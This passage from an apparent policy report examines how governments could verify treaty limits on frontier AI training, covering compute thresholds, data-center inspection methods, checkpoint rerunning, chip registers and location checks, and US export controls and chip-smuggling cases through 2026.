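This is a strong defense of the European law. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing and can contest the classification. If a dangerous model falls below it, the Commission can designate that model anyway. The defense is weaker for a treaty that forbids training above the threshold, because it would ban harmless models above the threshold and allow dangerous ones below it, with no trusted regulator to correct either mistake. Daley's proposed agreement is closer to a filter, because it would allow declared and monitored training runs above the threshold.

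Defenders also point out that governments can revise a threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state agency must review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend updates.

But revision has been slow even in the EU. The European Commission says the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, when only a handful of companies developed them. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Its internal priorities for 2026 did include a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold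 had still not changed by late July, a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

The parties to a treaty might also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Training compute for frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. If that continued, the largest run would grow 64-fold in three years, and a regulator that wanted to catch only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold. But a treaty meant to keep a specific dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower it, because better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for that capability. At Epoch's central estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold would have to fall by about 65% a year, with a range of 45% to 81%.

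Each revision would also help some countries more than others. A state with better algorithms but fewer chips would want to keep the old threshold, while one with more chips might want to lower it for everyone else and exempt its own existing models. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to exploit such arguments, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did. If every change needed ratification, a single legislature could delay a revision for years.

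Negotiators could let parties update a compute threshold through a simplified procedure, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its lists of controlled chemicals. The convention's parties first changed the lists this way in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. That was fast for a treaty, but at Epoch's central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 80% in the same time.

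The parties could also write a schedule of automatic reductions into the treaty. This would avoid a new negotiation each time, but they would have to agree on one rate in advance, which would be difficult because estimates vary widely. A falling threshold would also be harder to monitor. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 84 days takes about 28,000 H100 chips running at half of peak speed. If the threshold fell to 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, about 1,200 chips could reach it in the same time.

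## Inspecting data centers to verify limits on AI training

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts and to let each other monitor it. This is a version of Daley's test case. The agreement wouldn't ban any training, so a government would violate it only by hiding a run, misreporting one or obstructing the monitors.

### The size of a secret training run

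A government that wanted to hide a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have to hide a lot of equipment. An Nvidia H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the run would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. A new site of that size needs a substation and large cooling units, which satellites can photograph.

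Better chips make the run easier to hide. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation can reach about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed and about 2 kilowatts per chip, the same run would need about 13,000 chips and 26 megawatts. Eight-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, roughly doubles the speed, halving both figures. A government that also spread the run over a year instead of 90 days would need about 1,600 chips and 3 megawatts, less power than many ordinary data centers use.

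A government that already operates large data centers may not need a new building to hide a training run. A 45-megawatt run would use only 15% of the power at a declared 300-megawatt site, and inspectors could not distinguish it from other work by satellite.

### Four ways to break the agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Monitors have to check that governments and companies used their declared computing as they claimed and within the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing. Each task involves detecting two kinds of cheating, which the table shows for the agreement between the United States and China.

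| What monitors must establish | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|
| Developers did the work they declared | Declare a secret training run as a weather simulation |
| The declared work follows the rules | Declare a run truthfully but start it before monitors are in place |
| Declared data centers did nothing else | Train a model on chips that the declaration lists as idle |
| There are no hidden data centers | Train a model in an undeclared building |

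A cheater needs only one of these methods to work, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting the method that is hardest to detect. It could also split a run between two methods, for example by doing 6 × 10^25 FLOP on supposedly idle chips and 4 × 10^25 in a hidden building, so that neither part exceeds the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest making each check able to detect violations half as large, since at least one of the two parts must be half the total or more.

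### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Three rely on hardware and three on people. Each layer could in principle detect all four kinds of cheating by itself, so the others would serve as backups.

Security features inside the chips offer the most direct view of what they are doing. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of the code, data and model it used, which is a form of attestation. The record would reveal a training run disguised as a weather simulation, even if the power readings looked normal and no employee reported it. Chips could also stop working unless they regularly received a new license, which would make a hidden data center useless.

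But the inspected state would own the chips and could tamper with them, and the other state might not trust the company that made them. Security features in existing chips have a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

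**Network taps** are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, so taps could reveal a secret run on declared chips even if the chips' own records were forged. Manufacturers often package the fastest connections with the chips, so engineers would have to redesign those connections to tap them. Taps farther from the chips would miss more of the traffic, and no tap would help much if the host encrypted the traffic and withheld the key.

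**Physical sensors** measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Monitors would compare the readings with those expected from the declared work, and rerun some of that work to check that it was genuine. If the chips drew more power than the work needed, or the work seemed slower than necessary, the host might be running something else. This could catch a secret run even if the host had compromised both the chips and the network taps, because chips cannot compute without using power.

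Monitors cannot precisely calculate FLOP from power use, because a chip may perform anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is capable of, depending on the work. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, and monitors can account for 90% of the chip time over 90 days. The remaining 10% could supply about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a secret run above the threshold. At a site with 500,000 H100s, the same 10% could supply 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the monitors could miss an entire violation.

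**Whistleblowers** could reveal a hidden data center where monitors had no devices. Many people work on a frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper named 1,254, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Under the proposed programs, employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they would know if one was false. They would also meet inspectors regularly, which would make it harder for their government to silence them.

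**Interviews** could reveal information that people did not intend to disclose. For example, two engineers might give different accounts of what the same chips were doing in March. This method is cheap and has precedents, but its effectiveness depends on how well people can lie.

**National intelligence agencies** can look for secret projects without the host government's cooperation. They might intercept messages about a project even if its staff were loyal and the host had defeated every monitoring device. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But governments with weaker intelligence services would have to trust governments with stronger ones.

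The six layers reinforce one another, because a government that tampered with its chips would need engineers, who might report it. But the layers are not fully independent. A small, carefully vetted team could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews, and would be harder for foreign intelligence to penetrate. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make such a team more practical. The hardware layers share a different weakness, since taps and sensors work only where monitors have installed them.

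### A jointly verified data center

In a University of Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose combining simple verification hardware with a data center that both governments control, so that a government could prove what its chips did without showing the evidence to its rival.

Inspectors from the rival government would first confirm which machines were in a data center and how they were connected. Cameras, seals and other sensors would then show whether anyone had altered the equipment. The two governments would also install devices on the network connections between groups of chips. These devices would keep a full copy of the traffic for the host and send the rival only hashes of it, called cryptographic commitments, as in the scheme for sealed combat records.

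The host would later encrypt the data and send it to the jointly verified data center, which would probably be in a neutral country. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, rerun samples of the work and report whether the work complied with the agreement. Nothing would enter or leave the building without both governments' consent, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory in an emergency.

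The network devices would do a narrow job, so most of their components would not need the most advanced manufacturing. The two governments could build them together in an older chip factory and watch each other do it. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and deploying off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside AI chips would take several years to spread.

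Another version of the scheme would use confidential computing, a feature some AI chips already have. It protects data while a chip is processing it and lets two parties confirm which program is running. This could produce the hashes without new network devices, but the version on Nvidia's H100 generation is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A government would have plenty of opportunity to attempt such an attack on chips in its own building.

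The scheme could also stop a government from using a model before the checks were complete. Special hardware would encrypt the finished weights with keys from both governments, and the rival government would release its key only after the model passed. This would meet Nitze's standard unusually well, because a developer who failed the checks would not have a usable model. But the rival could delay a legitimate model for commercial or military reasons by withholding its key, so governments might find this hard to accept.

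### Rerunning part of a training run

During training, developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints. Suppose a developer saves 10,000 checkpoints, about one every 13 minutes, during a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Each segment between consecutive checkpoints then takes about 10^22 FLOP.

The developer hashes every checkpoint, the code and the training data, and gives the hashes to the monitors as the run proceeds. The monitors choose 30 segments of the run at random. For each one, the developer sends the starting checkpoint and the relevant data and code to the joint facility. Computers there confirm that these match the hashes, repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. With 1,000 H100s, each segment takes about seven hours and all 30 take about nine days. The facility repeats only 0.3% of the run, and it can start before the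 run ends.

If 10% of the segments were false, this sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were false, the chance would be about 26%, so rare cheating would usually go undetected, as it would in audits of drone attacks.

A developer could cheat by joining records from two different training runs and presenting them as one. Almost every segment would be genuine, so random sampling would probably miss the place where the records met. The weights would probably change abruptly at that point, and monitors can check all 10,000 segments for such a change with a test that takes little compute.

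A developer might also write "training" code that copied the next set of weights from a file disguised as data. The facility would get the expected result even though no training had taken place. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training, with each change to the weights calculated from the model's errors. Monitors could also require random starting weights and a random order for the data. They could also test whether each checkpoint performs especially well on the data the model has just seen, as a genuine one should.

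Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed several of these defenses and tested some, but Baker and colleagues describe the experiments as limited and warn that new attacks are possible. The same training can produce slightly different results on different chips, so monitors need to allow for small discrepancies without letting a forger exploit them. At least in the experiments, random variation between runs seemed small compared with the signs of cheating.

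In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers during training and learns from how good they are. Much of the data therefore does not exist when training begins, so the monitors cannot put it in a random order in advance. They would need other ways to show that the developer had not chosen the data to produce a forgery.

Rerunning segments shows that the developer did the work it declared, which lets monitors subtract that work from the site's capacity. Suppose the chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and genuine declared work accounts for 2.9 × 10^26. That leaves at most 10^25 FLOP for undeclared work, far below the threshold. A cheater would therefore try to exaggerate its permitted work, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice or by adding calculations that it never performed. Monitors would have to look for duplicate jobs and useless code as well as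 forged checkpoints.

### What is ready

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centers but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues wrote that month that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, including network taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides could secure.

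Some components already existed. The UK's AI Security Institute had used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, to run safety tests without exposing confidential information. Developers had also released an open-source tool that provided a limited form of certification of how a model was trained. Both are useful steps, but the pilot's participants were cooperating, while a treaty would have to work against a government with skilled hackers and physical control of the chips.

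Progress on chip monitoring still looked limited in June 2026. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) listed chip monitoring among the mechanisms that would need significant research and development before governments could use them. Even if serious work had begun in July 2025, the five-year estimate would run to mid-2030. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025, which does not suggest such an effort.

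Governments could start verifying limits on AI training sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for unfinished technology by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. These measures would help confirm that declared chips had not been moved, but not what the chips were computing.

A cap on the connections between chips could close part of that gap. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which requires little outside communication, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The two governments could cap connections in most of their data centers and concentrate the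 more demanding checks on the few sites where they permitted large training runs.

### Verifying limits on AI research

As better algorithms make compute thresholds less useful, a stricter treaty might restrict research into such algorithms. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such restrictions. The institute is a nonprofit that favors halting the development of AI far more capable than humans.

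Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. A 2025 study that Scher cites found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly 1/4,000 of the power of the 45-megawatt cluster. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

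Researchers often need far more computing to find out whether an idea that works in a small experiment also works at scale. Monitors who missed a government's secret experiments could therefore still detect a new training method if the government later used it in a declared data center, where reviewers could notice an unreported method in the code. The training-run agreement would give reviewers access to these data centers, although automated reviewers, rather than people, would probably have to read the code to protect commercial secrets. A government with a large hidden data center could avoid the review completely.

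The small number of specialists also makes verification easier. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research. Inspectors could work full-time inside the leading companies, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Whistleblower programs could follow the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting on an authoritarian government might value asylum for themselves and their family more than money.

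Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level, but he calls this figure speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret state program, whose staff would be protected by their own government. Several of the mechanisms could also do harm. A government that monitored researchers' computers or made researchers take lie detector tests could use the same powers against political opponents.

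Watching people could become much less useful if AI systems learned to do most AI research themselves, because a government would then need only chips and a capable model, not a large team whose members might talk. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research. The possibility of secret data centers is also among the main objections to monitoring training runs.

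### Hidden chips, stolen models and military sites

A government could hide a data center underground or underwater, or divide its chips among many small sites. If it spread 32,000 chips over 64 buildings, each would hold 500 chips and draw about 0.7 megawatts. Training across many sites is slower because the chips have to communicate over longer distances, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume this disadvantage will become small. The usual proposal is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Secret sites also need builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report them. But as more small sites become capable of a violation, monitors have to enter more buildings that have nothing to do with frontier AI, which makes the agreement more expensive and intrusive.

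A government could also steal the weights of a model trained by someone else, leaving inspectors no undeclared run to find. Better security is the main defense, and the hardware that encrypted finished weights for verification would help. According to Harack and colleagues, however, no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Theft alone would at most let the thief match the victim, so it might disturb the military balance less than a secret run that produced a better model. But the thief could train the stolen model further with less than 10^26 FLOP of its own, and would stay below the threshold unless the agreement also counted the original compute.

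Military data centers are the hardest sites to include. Exempting them would let governments move secret training there, but inspecting them could reveal which models the armed forces use and for what. Harack and colleagues propose delaying some checks until the information is less sensitive, and keeping AI computers away from other secret equipment so that inspectors do not see it. They also suggest studying data centers built into containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to undisclosed locations.

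Neither government would have to give up all secrecy about location for this scheme to work. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though that information could help an attacker. But a list of bases did not reveal how the weapons worked, whereas a full record of a military training run would include the model itself. The scheme would therefore depend on whether the joint facility could keep that record secret, and the technology for doing so is its least developed part.

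### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that improving the monitors can backfire, because equipment that is better at finding secret training runs may also be better at spying. This can shrink the range of agreements that both governments would accept.

Suppose the United States needs at least four inspections a year to be confident that China is complying, and China will allow up to six. They can agree on four, five or six. With better instruments, the United States needs only three. But if those instruments also reveal how quickly China could switch its chips to military work, China may allow only two, and no number satisfies both governments. In that case, better technology has worsened the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

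An instrument that collects more information may create the problem Daley describes, while one that gives the same assurance with less information would make Beijing more willing to accept inspections. A seal on a cabinet, for example, shows whether anyone has opened it but reveals nothing about the computation inside. How much power readings reveal depends on how often they are taken. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same danger and are still good enough to estimate how much computing a site has done.

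Even averaged readings would show when a country suddenly increased its computing, the kind of military information Daley worries about. The joint facility could keep the readings secret and report only whether they matched the declarations. Beijing would then have to trust that the facility leaked nothing else, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The two governments could begin with commercial sites and the least revealing checks while engineers worked on those problems, but this would leave military data centers available for a secret training run.

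## Tracking chips and stopping their diversion to military use

The United States is already trying a version of the chip tracking that could expose hidden data centers. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI, and wants to know where chips end up after they are legally sold. China has not agreed to these rules, so they are not arms control, but they show how chip tracking works against people trying to defeat it.

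### Counting chips from the factory

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scher names companies such as TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's AI chips. Inspectors could count chips as they left these companies' factories and start a register with a serial number for each one. High prices also make large purchases easier to trace. At $30,000 each, the 32,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $960 million, and a purchase that large usually leaves records with banks, insurers and customs officials.

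Owners would report every sale and move, and inspectors would look for gaps. If factories had shipped 500,000 chips to a country and inspectors could account for only 480,000 in its data centers, the missing 20,000 would be more than 60% of the number needed for that run. Some might have burned out, so owners would have to hand in dead chips or prove they had destroyed them.

The register would be weakest for chips that companies sold before it began. It would also need China's cooperation, because Washington cannot count the chips that leave the factories of SMIC, a Chinese company. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can make monitoring easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But they also give China a strong reason to make more of its own chips, which an American register would not include.

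### Timing a chip's reply

A register shows where a chip should be. A trusted server can remotely check where it actually is by timing the chip's reply to a message. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key (a secret code stored in its hardware) and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

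Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a request, the signals have covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in a Chinese city, because the nearest one is almost 2,000 kilometers away.

A smuggler who moved the chip to Shenzhen could not hide the move by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay the messages. Each message would still have to travel about 2,600 kilometers each way, and the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds in fiber. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fiber, so a state that could build a chain of radio relays might shorten the delay somewhat. Against such a state, a 10-millisecond reply would prove only that the chip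 was within 1,500 kilometers.

The reply time gives only a maximum distance. A chip in the next street could also take 10 milliseconds to reply if the network was busy or the cable took a long detour. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the radius, so accuracy depends on having servers close to the chip and fast connections to them. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. To show that a chip there was still in Vietnam, a server in the city would have to receive its reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, and a server in Singapore could not show it at all. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

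The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. However, it could not reliably distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

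The check locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A cheap computer near the server could then answer for a chip that was working in China. A smuggled chip that never connects to the server also looks the same as one that is broken or switched off. If 1% of 100,000 chips stopped replying, investigators would have to explain 1,000 absences, probably by visiting the owners.

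Location checks reveal much less than inspections do. Scher and Thiergart note that nobody has to enter the data center and that a check might reveal only the chip's general location. China has objected to tracking features anyway. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely, as well as American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It said it was protecting Chinese users' data and network security. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

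A location check does not require a remote off switch, but Beijing would have to trust that American hardware did not contain one. If the two governments agreed to track chips, they would probably need to design and examine the tracking feature together. China would also have reason to demand that American chips have it.

### American rules in late 2026

The US export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold for an advanced chip as 4,800.

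Congress was close to adding new laws to these rules in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include three bills in the annual defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, which it had done every year for half a century.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
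|---|---|---|
| License policy for China | In force since January | Lets officials approve some chip sales case by case |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |
| Chip Security Act | In the defense bill | Would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips |
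| AI Overwatch Act | In the defense bill | Would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | In the defense bill | Would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The Chip Security Act is the bill most relevant to verification. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office. The bill would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

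The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing. It also reports that the bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. These options differ greatly in strength, because a company's statement proves very little if the company itself is smuggling chips.

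On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how the software works. A program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It supports the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but without attestation. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

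Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about three times as many as the 10^26 run would need, but only a small share of the millions of data-center chips the company has sold. The number also does not show how well the software resists cheating. Customers control the servers it runs on, and a smuggler could simply disconnect them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed a starting date or any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

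Chip sales to China itself require licenses from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and it requires buyers to screen remote users.

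The cap allows a lot of training compute. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 200,000 would be more than six times the number of chips the 10^26 run needs. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The rule would still let the company apply to resume sales.

Separate rules restrict many exports to a "military end user" in China. The term covers the armed forces, police and intelligence services, as well as any company whose work is intended to support military uses. Exporters can check a customer against government lists, but a new front company will not be on them. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to extend some of the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. It then suspended the change, and its *Extension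 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027.

### How smugglers have moved chips

In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. It alleged that they delivered 400 A100s, an older data-center chip, between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Prosecutors cited false paperwork and more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China. Fleet Intelligence would not have helped find the 400 A100s, because it does not support that chip.

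A month later the department announced a larger case, in which a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. This would fool an inspector who read the label on the box, but not a check that used the key inside the chip, provided somebody later connected the chip to a computer network. People inside the supply chain can also divert chips. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

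Smuggling is probably much larger than the cases that reach court suggest. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location verification, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips into China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, slightly more than the 10^26 run needs. If the report is right, smuggling supplied enough chips for a militarily significant violation before Nvidia had a location tool in wide use.

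Chips can also be diverted at the factory. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip from TSMC, which American rules barred from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had made the chip for another customer, apparently without knowing it would go to Huawei. American officials later told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these chips. Location checks on Nvidia's products could not have detected this, because the chips were Huawei's own design. A register would have recorded the chips leaving the factory, but under the other customer's name.

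These cases came to light through payments, paperwork and a laboratory teardown. Such evidence can support a prosecution, but it often emerges only after the chips have been delivered. Location checks could cut the time to detect smuggling from months to days if smuggled chips stopped responding to the checks and somebody investigated promptly. That would be an improvement by Nitze's standard, since a large training run takes months.

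### Where a chip is, who uses it and for what

Export rules often treat a chip's location, user and purpose as one problem, but each needs a different check. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company whose parent is in China. Engineers in China log in remotely and train a model to find trucks in aerial photographs. The chips pass every location check because they never leave Malaysia. A check on the customer might reveal the Chinese parent. Only monitoring the workload could help show whether the model was for counting traffic or choosing targets.

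The United States long left this kind of rental largely unregulated. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover sales of computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this in November. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

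The 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just below the European Union's threshold for its strictest model rules. The 1,000 chips in Malaysia would exceed the American limit.

The rule relies on exporters to ask whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data center later rents them to Chinese companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so an exporter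 cannot safely avoid asking. Host governments could help check the answers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

A customer could still get around the rule by renting through a company with no visible Chinese owner, or by renting 700 H100s from each of ten operators so that none exceeded the limit. The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to work as a unified whole. But each operator would see only its own chips, and might not know that the customer had connected them to the others.

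The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority to regulate rentals. A company could cite that support to argue that the bureau had exceeded its powers.

Customer checks cannot establish military use when civilian and military users share the same services. A cloud company sees an account, a payment and a stream of encrypted data. The account may belong to a university whose engineers study crop disease and also work for the navy, or to a contractor that serves both a delivery company and an air force. Training a model to recognize vehicles takes much the same code and many of the same photographs whether it is for the delivery company or the air force. Even the engineers may not know who will use their model.

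The army may not need to rent any chips, because a civilian company could train a general-purpose model and publish its weights, and officers could download them and run the model on their own computers. Jones Day reports that the remote-access rule also requires a license when foreign data centers train models for Chinese companies, but a license requirement cannot stop people from copying weights that are already public.

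The rule makes one exception based on how the chips are used. It requires no license for computing that a Chinese company uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, but the supplier must file a notice with the bureau. The notice does not prove what ran on the chips, so without monitoring, a company could also use them to train other models.

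Checks that reveal more about how chips are used also expose more confidential information. A location check may reveal only the country a chip is in, while a customer check reveals a data center's clients, whose identities are often commercial secrets. Monitoring workloads could reveal the model itself. A government might therefore accept location checks years before it accepted workload monitoring, the only one of the three that bears directly on military use.

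### Small chips in weapons

American officials want to keep advanced chips from China partly because of their military value. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) lists military uses including faster and more accurate planning, logistics and decision-making, along with radar, jamming and signals intelligence. Some of this work needs large models and data centers, so chip tracking could limit it, but the chips that let a drone find its own target are much smaller.

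Investigators have found modules from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family in Russian drones. Nvidia rates the most powerful module in the family at up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is at most 2,200, less than half of the main export threshold and about a seventh of an H100's. Versions that cost a few hundred dollars are far slower but can still run target recognition. A large version of YOLOv5, the program in Russia's V2U drone, needs about 110 billion operations to examine one image. At 30 images a second, that is 3.3 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of an H100's peak speed.

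Training the program requires a bigger chip, but a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform the required 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours. A register with one chip in 100,000 unaccounted for would be excellent for verifying limits on frontier training, yet the missing chip could train the recognition software for an entire drone fleet. The state could also rent an H100 legally, since the American limit on remote access is about 750 times higher.

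Governments could lower the thresholds to include drone chips, but would then have to track cheap modules that students, factories and robot makers buy in large numbers. These chips can work for their whole lives without an internet connection, so a server could not time their replies to check their location. A loitering munition also destroys its chip on its first mission. Militaries could still use the processors in ordinary phones. Apple rates the AI processor in the iPhone 15 Pro, released in 2023, at 35 trillion operations a second, about ten times what the large version of the object-detection model YOLOv5 needs.

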